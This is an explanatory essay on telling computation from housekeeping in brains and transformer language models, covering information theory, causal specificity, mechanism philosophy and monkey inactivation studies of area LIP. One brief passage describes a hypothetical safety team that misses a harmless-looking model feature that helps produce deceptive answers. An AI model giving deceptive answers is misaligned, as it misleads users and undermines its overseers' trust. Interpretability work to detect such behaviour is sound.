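# Telling computation from housekeeping in brains and language models

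## What are computing and housekeeping in a brain and in a language model?

Every program on a computer depends on the processor's power supply and its clock, a circuit that sends out regular pulses so that the parts of the chip change state in step. If either stops, a spreadsheet, a chess program and a video game all fail, but neither determines their results. When the spreadsheet adds 2 and 3, one part of the chip fetches the next instruction from memory, a decoder turns it into electrical signals, small stores called registers hold the numbers, and an adder combines them to produce 5. If the 3 is changed to a 4, the signals in the registers and the adder change, and so does the answer, while the clock ticks as before. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe these steps in the MOS 6502, the chip of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They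 studied the chip as if it were a laboratory animal, and even disabled its transistors one at a time.

Engineers know what each part of a chip does because they have its circuit diagram. Nobody has a diagram of a brain, or of the neural network behind a language model, that shows what each part does. Neuroscientists have to work out from experiments which activity produces an answer and which keeps the tissue running. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings, also have to use experiments to tell computation from housekeeping.

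Activity in a brain or a language model can be computation, housekeeping or noise. *Computation* is activity whose differences carry information about the task and change the system's output. *Housekeeping*, or support, is activity that keeps the system able to compute but does not select the answer. *Noise* is variation that neither carries task information nor supports the system, though researchers often use the word for whatever they cannot yet explain.

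Whether an activity counts as computation or housekeeping depends on the task. A laptop's supply voltage is housekeeping while the machine adds numbers, but if the program's job is to display the battery level, the voltage determines the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) argues that an explanation of a mechanism in a language model holds for a particular behaviour and a particular set of examples. An account of how a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not automatically explain how it answers factual questions. The labels also apply to activities rather than to whole parts. A nerve cell spends energy holding its resting voltage steady, which is housekeeping, while its pulses may carry the answer.

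### The brain

Neurons are the brain's long-distance signalling cells. Textbooks usually give their number as 86 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced that figure to a study of four male brains. After adding a study of five female brains, Goriely concluded that the average could lie between 61 and 99 billion.

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Input from other cells raises or lowers this voltage, and when it rises past a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the axon, a thin and sometimes very long fibre, to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next. At most synapses the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, forms about 7,000 synapses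 on average, according to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*. Spikes from a given neuron are much alike, so they convey information mostly through which neurons fire, how often and when.

Anatomists divide the cortex into areas, such as the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes. These divisions are much less certain than the floor plan of a chip. Jonas and Kording point out that specialists disagree about how to draw them, and that for most areas nobody knows how the output depends on the input.

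The human brain contains about 84 billion cells that are not neurons, most of them glia, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Glia hold neurons in place, insulate them from one another and supply them with nutrients and oxygen, which arrive through a dense network of blood vessels. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses up to 20% of its resting energy. All this sounds like housekeeping. Biologists no longer believe, as they once did, that glia only give structural support, and the role of one type, the star-shaped astrocyte, is now in dispute.

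Experimenters can *record* a brain's activity or *silence* part of the brain. Recording means measuring activity without changing it, for example with fine electrodes that pick up the spikes of single neurons. In a typical recording experiment on vision, experimenters show an animal the same set of images many times and count the spikes each time. They repeat the images because a neuron's response to the same image varies. Silencing, which neuroscientists call inactivation, means temporarily stopping tissue from working and observing any effect on behaviour. Experimenters can inject a drug, cool the area, shine light on neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein, or give a compound that acts only on an engineered receptor. These techniques differ in how small a region they reach, how quickly they act and whether they can target one type of cell.

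### The language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high score.

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running internal state at that token's position. The state then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Writing $h_{\ell}$ for the state after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the step as

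$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

So the state at any depth is the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range.) This picture of the transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between layers. What one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it by adding its negative. The paper reports hints that some components do this routinely and compares the job to memory management, which would make it housekeeping. It also allows that such a component might delete information only in certain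 cases, in which case the deletion could well affect the answer.

The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for a set of *attention heads*, which move information between positions. They are indispensable. With no layers at all, as Elhage and colleagues show, a transformer can predict the next token only from the current one: it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but at the word "is" it has no access to "France". A head solves this by comparing positions. At position $t$ it computes a query vector $q_t$, and at every position $j$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The match between query and key gives a raw score, $s_{tj} = q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A function named softmax then turns the raw scores into weights:

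$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{s_{tr}}}.$$

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at position $t$.

An attention head's weights must sum to one. Three raw scores of 0 give weights of one third each, and so do three raw scores of −5. The head therefore cannot give every token zero weight, even when no earlier token is useful, and in many models the spare weight goes to an "attention sink", often the first token.

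The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically about four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. According to Barez and colleagues, attention usually routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final state into the *logits*, the raw scores for the next token, and a softmax turns those into probabilities.

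When we replace "France" with "Italy" in the prompt, the activity that changes with the country and makes "Rome" more likely than "Paris" is computation for this task. Housekeeping is activity that stays the same for every country but without which the model would produce gibberish.

Recording and silencing are both far easier in a language model than in a brain. A researcher with access to the model can read every internal number, and the same input gives the same numbers on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. The counterpart of silencing is *ablation*, which replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input.

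### Mutual information

The definition of computation speaks of activity that "carries information", and information theory gives the phrase a measure. It starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable $X$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin, since one yes-or-no question settles how it landed. The *mutual information* between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$, on average:

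$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Suppose an experimenter shows a spot of light on the left or on the right with equal probability, so that the uncertainty about its side is 1 bit. If a neuron always fires for the left and never for the right, seeing its response removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information between response and side is 1 bit. If the neuron fires on half the trials whichever side the light is on, its response removes none of it, and the mutual information is 0. Most real cases fall in between. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) gives the example of two coins, each fair by itself, that land the same way up 80% of the time. Seeing one coin leaves roughly 0.7 bits of uncertainty about the other, so each carries roughly 0.3 bits about the other.

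Something that never varies has zero entropy, so it cannot carry information about anything. A perfectly steady supply voltage therefore has zero mutual information with the sum the processor is computing. So does a clock that ticks the same way for every pair of numbers, even though the processor cannot add them without it.

Neuroscientists also write the formula the other way round, as the total variability of a neuron's response minus the variability that remains when the stimulus stays the same. They call this second quantity "noise entropy". Noise in this statistical sense is broader than the label above, because it includes all variation that the stimulus does not account for, including any variation that may be useful to the animal.

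Mutual information is symmetric, so it has no direction. The neuron carries as much information about the light as the light carries about the neuron. Mutual information also doesn't describe a mechanism. Timme and Lapish note that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, their activity is related to some extent, but we can't tell from that value whether one excites or inhibits the other.

### Observing and intervening

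Finding the direction of influence takes a different kind of experiment. In *When Two Become One*, Chicharro and Ledberg (2012) imagine two neurons, A and B, where B's voltage tends to rise just after A fires. A may be acting on B, or a third source may be driving both. To find out, the experimenter injects current into A to make it fire and checks whether B still responds.

An extreme case brings out the difference. Let a third neuron, C, fire on half of all trials, and let A and B each fire exactly when C does, with no connection between the two. Someone who only watches will find that B fires on every trial on which A fires, and that A and B share a full bit of mutual information. Someone who forces A to fire on trials picked at random will find B firing on half of them, just as it does anyway. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who put this distinction into mathematical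 form,

$$P(B \mid A) = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(B \mid do(A)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The first expression describes trials on which A happened to fire, and the second describes trials on which someone made it fire. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the *do* operation erases every arrow that points into A. C no longer affects A, so any remaining link between A and B must run from A to B.

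Most recording experiments combine intervention and observation. The experimenter intervenes by choosing the image on the screen, so a reliable change in a neuron's firing is an effect of the image. But the experimenter only observes the neuron, and its firing may predict which button a monkey presses without influencing the press. Silencing or stimulating the neuron is an intervention on the neuron itself.

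A researcher can intervene exactly in a language model by overwriting one internal number partway through a run, and the model then calculates every later step from the new value. Interventions in a brain are usually less precise. Light-based stimulation, for example, tends to activate many neurons at once. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* that any of those neurons could then be the one that made a downstream cell fire.

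### What a wrong label does

Mislabeling support as computation is one of two labeling mistakes that produce a wrong account of a system. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors in their chip to six underlying signals, one of the six closely followed the clock. An investigator without the circuit diagram might reasonably suppose that such a strong, regular signal was central to the processing, and search the clock pulses for an addition that the adder performs.

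The opposite mistake is to dismiss computation as support or noise, which leaves the account incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that studies a language model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. The team examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But an untested feature with a harmless-sounding description can still help to produce a deceptive answer.

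## What makes a part count as computing rather than supporting?

Computing parts and supporting parts are easy to mistake for each other because losing either can have the same result. A monkey cannot move its eyes to a target if it stops breathing or if it loses the circuits that direct its gaze.

In *Beyond cognitive myopia*, Haueis (2018) divides the functions of neural tissue into cognitive and noncognitive ones. Cognitive functions process information that bears on the animal's behaviour, and they include perception and emotion as well as reasoning. Noncognitive functions maintain and repair the nervous system or other parts of the body. For example, a neuron can live for decades, but many of its proteins last only minutes to weeks, so the cell must constantly replace them. Haueis uses "cognitive myopia" to mean the assumption that everything neural tissue does is cognitive. Researchers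 who assume this tend either to interpret maintenance as information processing or to discard it as noise.

### The knob and the switch

Haueis separates cognitive from noncognitive functions by their *causal specificity*, or how finely changes in a cause control changes in its effect. The philosopher James Woodward illustrated the idea with a radio. The tuning knob has a specific effect on what the listener hears because each position brings in a different station, whereas the power switch turns every station on or off together. Haueis argues that clear cases of cognitive function affect behaviour in the way the knob affects the sound, while clear cases of noncognitive function work like the switch.

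The frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps direct gaze, works like a knob. Some of its neurons form a map of which point in view stands out most, and changing the activity on that map changes exactly where the animal looks next. The breathing circuits in the brainstem are more like a switch. Many different disturbances of them affect gaze in the same coarse way, by making the animal dizzy, confused or unconscious. The link is just as coarse in the other direction, since the breathing rhythm stays much the same whether the animal looks left or right.

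In Haueis's terms, the eye-field activity is *operative* in the gaze mechanism, meaning it brings about the eye movement. Breathing is an *enabling condition*, something the mechanism needs to run but that does not determine where the eyes go. Haueis treats specificity as evidence that an activity is operative, not as the definition of *operative*, and notes that the philosophers who introduced the term never fully analysed it.

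*Subsistence functions* keep the whole organism alive. They include breathing, digestion, circulation and basic movements such as walking. Circuits called central pattern generators often carry them out. The neurons in these circuits excite and inhibit one another to produce a rhythm without sensory input, and some keep it up even when isolated from the animal. People breathe faster under mental load, but a review of the experiments found the same rise whether the load came from a memory task, an attention task or mental arithmetic. Breathing rate therefore reflects mental effort but is little help in identifying the task.

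*Infrastructural functions* protect neural tissue while it computes. Haueis's example is gain control in the cortex, which stops circuits from over-exciting themselves. Chandelier cells, which are inhibitory, connect to the cortex's main excitatory neurons where those neurons' spikes begin, so they can block spikes directly. When Zhu and colleagues upset the balance of excitation and inhibition in cortical circuits in 2004, chandelier firing rose 22-fold, while the firing of other neurons rose only 1.6-fold. On Haueis's account, chandelier cells give excitatory neurons a window in which to fire when activity is low, scale down their firing when it is moderate, and strongly inhibit them when it is high. The effect depends on how active the circuit is, regardless of what it is processing. If chandelier cells are lost, sensory signals can trigger a seizure.

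Subsistence is also easier to isolate in an experiment than infrastructure. A breathing circuit runs whether or not the animal is thinking, but gain control starts only when a circuit is busy, so it may be impossible in practice to separate gain control from the computation it protects.

Haueis admits that the scale from knob to switch has no natural break. For example, changes in neural gain across the whole brain alter attention and learning by degrees, like a knob, but affect many tasks at once, like a switch. Circuits in the hypothalamus that track the body's energy needs are also hard to classify, because they do represent something, but it is the state of the body rather than the outside world. Haueis claims only to sort the clear cases, and the philosopher Rosa Cao has argued that support and computation are entangled in the brain.

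### Measuring specificity

If specificity comes in degrees, a number for it would help. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, use the mutual information between *interventions* on a cause $C$ and the effect $E$ that follows:

$$I(\hat{C};E) = \sum_{c} p(\hat{c}) \sum_{e} p(e \mid \hat{c}) \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid \hat{c})}{p(e)}.$$

The hat marks a cause that someone sets, as in Pearl's *do* operation. Here $p(\hat{c})$ is how often the experimenter chooses the setting $c$, and $p(e)$ is how often the effect $e$ occurs across all those choices. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this version has a direction. Turning the knob changes the sound, but playing a different sound through the loudspeaker does not turn the knob.

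Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, works through a radio with eight stations, on which a listener hears one of nine things: a station or silence. If the power is always on and every knob position is equally likely, anyone who hears the sound knows where the knob is, and the knob scores $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If the power is on for only a fraction $p$ of the time, the knob makes a difference only then, and it scores $3p$ bits. The switch scores the entropy of its own setting, because a listener can always tell whether the radio is on:

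$$I(\hat{S};A) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Share of time the power is on | Knob (bits) | Switch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0 |
| 99% | 2.97 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.81 |

When the power is on a quarter of the time, the ranking reverses and the switch scores as the more specific cause, even though the radio and its wiring are the same in every row. The scores cross at about 29%.

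Griffiths and colleagues conclude that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the settings of the cause. So two laboratories using different distributions could score the same tissue differently and both be right. Over a normal day, breathing hardly ever stops, so a breathing circuit scores almost nothing for its effect on gaze. But if an experimenter silences the circuit on half of the trials, it can score up to one bit.

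Always using the distribution of ordinary life pushes power switches to the bottom of the ranking, but it also pushes down everything else that rarely changes. A neuron that triggers an escape leap on one occasion in a thousand can score at most about 0.01 bits, even if it determines whether the animal jumps.

### Permissive and instructive causes

Embryologists distinguish *instructive* from *permissive* causes, much as the knob differs from the switch. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells between salamander embryos and produced an embryo with two heads. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build a head and that the transplant only triggered them to do so. That made the transplant a permissive cause, although biologists had first thought it sent instructions for building the head. Woodward suggested that permissive causes might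 simply be the less specific ones.

Calcott thinks the knob and the switch should be measured hierarchically, rather than by comparing their scores as if they were competing causes, because the switch controls whether the knob has any influence. The knob scores 3 bits when measured with the power held on and 0 with it held off. The switch controls which of these two relations between knob and sound is in force, and it scores 1 bit for that if the power is on half the time.

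Whether a part counts as computing can depend on whether parts are scored separately or together. Suppose a monkey sees a light on the left or the right, and a cue tells it to press the button on the same side or the opposite side. If the side and the cue both vary at random, each gives 0 bits of information about the button on its own. With the cue held fixed, the side gives a full bit. The neurons that carry the cue determine how the light maps onto the button, which is surely computation, but ranking parts by their separate scores would miss them.

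The hierarchical analysis does find them, but it assigns them 1 bit for selecting between two relations, the same as the power switch. The relations themselves differ, because the button depends on the light whichever cue is given, while the radio's knob has no effect when the power is off.

Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replies that a direct comparison of causes works after all, provided that one measures two things. Woodward had described two kinds of specificity, and mutual information captures only the range of a cause's influence. The other kind is one-to-one specificity, the degree to which each setting of the cause goes with exactly one effect and each effect with exactly one setting. Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, gives the example of an enzyme that binds only one substance. Smoking and lung cancer lack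 this specificity, since smoking has many effects and lung cancer has many causes. Bourrat's measure of it is the uncertainty left over on both sides,

$$VI(E;\hat{C}) = H(E \mid \hat{C}) + H(\hat{C} \mid E),$$

which is zero for a perfect one-to-one match. For the radio that is on half the time, the formula gives 2.5 bits for the knob and 1.5 for the switch. On this figure alone the switch is actually closer to one-to-one, so the measure can't pick out the instructive cause by itself, and Bourrat uses it only together with mutual information.

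Bourrat also equates permissive causes with background conditions, such as the oxygen around a match, and instructive causes with triggers, such as striking it. In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott (2019) objects that Bourrat conflates different distinctions and gives no good reason to think that the measure tracks what interests biologists. The salamander case supports the first objection, because the transplanted cells were clearly a trigger, yet biologists classed them as permissive. An event inside a brain or a language model can likewise start a process at a particular moment without shaping its result.

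### A second condition

Even with the distribution fixed, a decision and a power supply can get the same score. Suppose a monkey presses left or right equally often, and one group of neurons determines which. If an experimenter sets those neurons at random, their effect on the press scores 1 bit. If an experimenter turns a radio off on half of the trials, the power switch's effect on whether there is any sound also scores 1 bit. A cause with two settings can't score higher than 1 bit, however much computing goes into choosing the setting.

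What separates them is how the part gets its setting. In the monkey, the neurons are in one state when the light is on the left and in another when it is on the right. The radio's switch stays where it is whatever the stations broadcast. So computation requires a second condition, that the part's own state varies with the task's input. Writing $X$ for the input, $P$ for the part's state and $Y$ for the output, the two conditions are

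$$I(\hat{X};P) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{P};Y) > 0.$$

The power switch satisfies only the right-hand condition. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes an example of the opposite case from the philosopher Carl Craver. Blood flow in the brain increases when a person performs a mental task, but preventing the increase does not stop the person from performing it.

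The experimenter also has to vary only the feature of the input that the task is about. Otherwise breathing would pass the left-hand condition, because people breathe faster when working on hard problems than on easy ones. If the left and right lights are equally easy to see, the breathing rate should be the same for both.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

Philosophers of science reached a similar pair of conditions by asking which parts of an organism belong to the mechanism for a given behaviour. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test called *mutual manipulability*. A part belongs to the mechanism if experimenters can change the behaviour by changing the part and change the part by changing the behaviour. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. If the touch neuron ALML belongs to the mechanism, silencing it should disturb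 the retreat, and making the worm retreat from a touch should make ALML fire. Craver wanted the test to exclude background conditions. A person needs a heartbeat to complete a word from its first few letters, but Craver did not count the heartbeat as part of the mechanism for completing words.

Baumgartner and Casini, who developed the objection partly with Alexander Gebharter, argue that nobody can carry out the second half of this test as Craver defined it. To show that changing one thing changes another, an experimenter must affect the second only through the first. But the worm's retreat consists of what its neurons and muscles do, so changing the retreat already involves changing some of that activity. Any intervention on the whole must therefore also affect the parts directly, not only through the whole, which breaks the rule.

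In their reply, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, give up the idea of intervening on a whole to affect its parts. Experimenters, they point out, really intervene on the start of the process, which here is the touch, and measure a stage in the middle and the retreat at the end. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between start and end. Three results are jointly enough to establish this:

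- The experimenter touches the head while silencing ALML, and the retreat fails or changes.
- The experimenter stimulates ALML directly, and the worm retreats.
- The experimenter touches the head, and ALML fires as the worm retreats.

The activity that the experimenter produces or blocks must also match, in kind and range, the activity that a touch produces. Extreme stimulation can kill an ALML neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair cannot, so the neuron's death would not show how the worm responds to touch. The same problem arises when a researcher overwrites a number inside a language model with a value the model never reaches on its own.

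Baumgartner and Casini answer that a part could pass every one of these tests and still transmit nothing. Their counterexample is abstract, but in the worm it would be a neuron that responds to touch only when the worm is hungry and affects the retreat only when the worm is well fed. Silencing or stimulating the neuron would change the retreat in fed worms, and recordings would show it responding to touch in hungry ones, with matching levels of activity throughout. But no signal would pass from the touch to the retreat through that neuron. The example also defeats the pair of inequalities above, unless both hold under the same circumstances. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the circumstances fixed, blocking the other routes and checking whether the input still changes the output, which is close to causal mediation.

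The two camps also disagree about parts that stay the same during a task, as most housekeeping seems to. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. The bicycle can't be ridden without it, but pedalling does not change the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as part of the mechanism, as a standing condition. This is one reason they present their test as sufficient but not necessary. The other is redundancy. Removing one kidney has little effect because the remaining kidney takes over, although both normally do the work.

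Baumgartner and Casini reply that if pedalling does not affect a part, that part cannot lie causally between pedalling and moving. They add that if standing conditions count, gravity and mild temperatures will count too. Their own theory, No De-Coupling, leaves the bracket out. On this theory, a part belongs to the mechanism if it is in one of the smallest sets of parts such that anything that changes the behaviour also changes at least one member of the set. This must remain true however many further causes investigators discover.

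The objection about gravity seems right, but we can tell computation from support without settling that dispute, because belonging to a mechanism and computing are different properties. On either view, the bracket is support because it does not vary with the pedalling.

### Function by role and function by history

Calling an activity computation because of what it contributes to a task relies on a *causal-role* theory of function, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Cummins in 1975. On this theory, a component's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The investigator chooses the capacity, so whether a component counts as computation or housekeeping depends on the task. The circuits that control breathing are housekeeping when the capacity is directing gaze, but they are central to the mechanism when it is keeping carbon dioxide in the blood steady,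 because they respond to signals about the blood's chemistry and adjust breathing accordingly.

Haueis adopts the causal-role theory because it allows breathing and gain control to have functions that are not cognitive. But Haueis concedes that the theory alone is not enough to show that these functions differ in kind from cognitive ones, because an opponent could say that the two are just contributions to different capacities. Haueis therefore adds facts about how the circuits are organised and how they evolved.

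Ruth Millikan and other philosophers developed a rival theory based on *selection history*, in which a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that led natural selection to preserve them. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, even though doctors find the sound useful. On this theory, housekeeping is activity that selection preserved because it kept the tissue or the body in working order, and it remains housekeeping whatever task an experimenter sets.

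Causal-role and selection-history theories can disagree about the same cells. Suppose that selection preserved chandelier cells because they prevent seizures, and that in one laboratory task their inhibition happens to switch the animal's choice from left to right depending on what it sees. A causal-role theorist would call this computation for that task, while a selection-history theorist would call the inhibition housekeeping and its influence on the choice a side effect.

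The historical label is more stable, but it is much harder to check because we can't rerun evolution. A part's function can also change as it evolves, so the historical theory has to specify how much later selection is enough to change the label. For example, Haueis considers it possible that some cortical circuits descend from pattern generators and now process information, a function their ancestors lacked.

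A language model also has a history, its training, which adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Researchers can repeat the training to see when a component appears, though this is expensive. But training can improve predictions by making the model more stable as well as by improving the information it uses, so the fact that training preserved a component does not show whether it computes or supports.

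## If removing a part spoils the behaviour, did that part compute it?

The part may have computed the behaviour, but a failure after removal is weak evidence that it did. Removal can show that a part affects the output, as a radio's power switch does, but not that the part's state varies with the task's input. A harmless removal can also mislead, because a brain or a model may work without a part it normally uses.

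### The dispute over area LIP

Much of what neuroscientists believe about how brains make decisions comes from studies of the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a small region of the monkey's parietal cortex. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots, decides whether they drift left or right overall, and answers by looking at one of two targets. Many LIP neurons fire faster and faster if the motion favours the target they respond to, and their firing climbs more steeply when the motion is stronger. This climb looks like a running total of the evidence. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) behave more like motion detectors. Their firing jumps when the motion starts, then stays at a level that depends on the motion's strength and direction.

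In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues recorded from both areas in two rhesus macaques, using drifting striped patches instead of dots. They measured how well a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed identical from trial to trial. This measure, called choice probability, is 0.5 for a neuron that predicts nothing and 1 for a neuron that predicts every choice. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so judging by the recordings alone, LIP is much closer to the decision.

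Silencing gave the opposite ranking. Katz and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that stops nerve cells from firing, at the sites where they had found the most typical MT or LIP neurons. Electrodes a millimetre away confirmed that the tissue had gone quiet, and the silenced region reached at least 2.5 mm in every direction. They then fitted the monkeys' choices with the curve

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}},$$

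where $x$ is the strength of the motion towards one target and $P$ is the probability of choosing that target. The slope $\beta$ measures the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and $\alpha$ measures any bias towards one side. Silencing MT cut the sensitivity by 68.5%. Silencing LIP cut it by 3.7%, a difference small enough to be chance, and had no detectable effect on the bias.

A monkey with $\beta = 2$ and no bias, for example, chooses correctly 88% of the time at a motion strength of 1. This falls to 65% after the MT reduction and to 87% after the LIP reduction. The non-significant LIP result does not prove that there was no effect. The reported test statistic is consistent with a true loss of up to roughly 9% in LIP, but that is still far smaller than the loss in MT.

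The monkeys did as well as ever when the experimenters moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT tissue did not serve, so drowsiness does not explain the MT result. The LIP injections also affected behaviour, but in a separate task, where the monkeys saw two brief flashes and could look at either remembered position for a reward. With LIP silenced on one side of the brain, they chose the target on the opposite side of the visual field about 9 percentage points less often, and their eye movements to that side landed less accurately. Problems on that side are expected, because each half of the brain mainly serves the opposite half of the visual field.

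Katz and colleagues concluded that decision signals in LIP are probably not critical for computing this kind of decision. The signals might be feedback from areas that had already computed the decision, or a by-product of long training. The paper also leaves open the possibility that LIP contributes to the decision but is dispensable because other areas work on it in parallel.

Other laboratories did find effects. Zhou and Freedman silenced LIP with the same drug in 2019 and found small biases. Freedman called the parietal cortex "an important hub for guiding decisions" in UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*. According to *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, his group's inactivation work indicates that LIP has a causal role in evaluating what the animal sees, as well as in planning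 where it will look. Katz and colleagues had placed one of the two choice targets, but never the moving stimulus, in the silenced part of the visual field. They suggested that placing the stimulus there might reveal more of what LIP does.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that the earlier experiments had silenced too little tissue and that the rest of the brain had compensated. In each of four monkeys, they first mapped the stretch of LIP, 6 to 10 mm long, whose neurons keep firing while the animal plans an eye movement, because these neurons seem to accumulate evidence. They then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz's and Freedman's groups had, using muscimol in three monkeys and, in the fourth, an engineered receptor that suppresses neurons when the animal receives the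 drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first.

All four monkeys became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced tissue. In the first 100 trials of the sessions with a clear effect, they chose correctly about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side and 80–100% when it was on the other. The bias then shrank and was almost gone by trial 500. The electrodes showed that the tissue was still silent, so the drug had not worn off. In a simple test at the end of the session, two of the monkeys could pick a treat from either side, and they still strongly preferred the unaffected side. So they had recovered on the decision task, but the underlying neglect of one side remained. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the bias also grew weaker from one session to the next.

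Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". An area can contribute to a decision in the intact brain even if the brain can soon do without it. They attribute the earlier null result to the smaller volume, which would have spared many relevant neurons and allowed faster compensation. They add that the conspicuous moving patches in Katz's display may have let the monkeys decide at a glance, with little need to accumulate evidence.

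Compensation alone does not explain the null result very well. Katz and colleagues looked for it and found no trend in accuracy within sessions. In 13 of the 21 LIP sessions they also tested the monkeys while the drug was still flowing in, and saw no systematic change. In six further sessions they put both targets on the same side, so that the other half of the brain could help less, and found no clear effect. If the monkeys compensated, they must have done so as fast as the drug spread. The smaller silenced volume seems the more likely reason.

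The fading bias also leaves open what LIP contributes. If LIP adds up the evidence, silencing it might be expected to make the monkey less sensitive to that evidence, but Jeurissen and colleagues found no consistent change in sensitivity. They attribute this to having silenced LIP in only one half of the brain, since the other half represents the evidence for both options. That is reasonable, but a monkey would also become reluctant to choose one side if LIP only helped direct attention or gaze. Katz's monkeys showed the same reluctance in a task with no evidence to weigh. Silencing therefore supports the view that LIP influences choices in a normal monkey, but the evidence that the brain adds up evidence in LIP still comes mainly from recordings.

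### Silencing one area and disturbing another

Katz's MT result is easy to accept because MT neurons respond to motion and the monkeys lost their ability to judge it. But a sudden loss in one area can also disrupt a second area that does the computing.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), using two learned skills that survive permanent brain damage. In the first, rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat settled into its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work from the same laboratory had shown that rats can still perform the sequence after their motor cortex is destroyed. Yet when Otchy and colleagues silenced part of the motor cortex with the drug muscimol, performance collapsed in all five rats, although the drug reached far less tissue than the surgery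 had removed. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the surgery it performed the sequence as well as before. Stimulating the motor cortex with light for as little as 50 milliseconds also disrupted the movement.

A researcher who ran only the temporary experiment would have concluded that the motor cortex produces the movement, and one who ran only the permanent experiment that it plays no part.

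An adult male zebra finch sings a song that hardly varies. The song depends on a brain nucleus called HVC, which probably sets its timing. A smaller nucleus, Nif, sends HVC excitatory input. When researchers silenced Nif with the drug muscimol, five birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of a young bird or of an adult without HVC. The same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC could not explain the breakdown. In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif permanently. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much as before.

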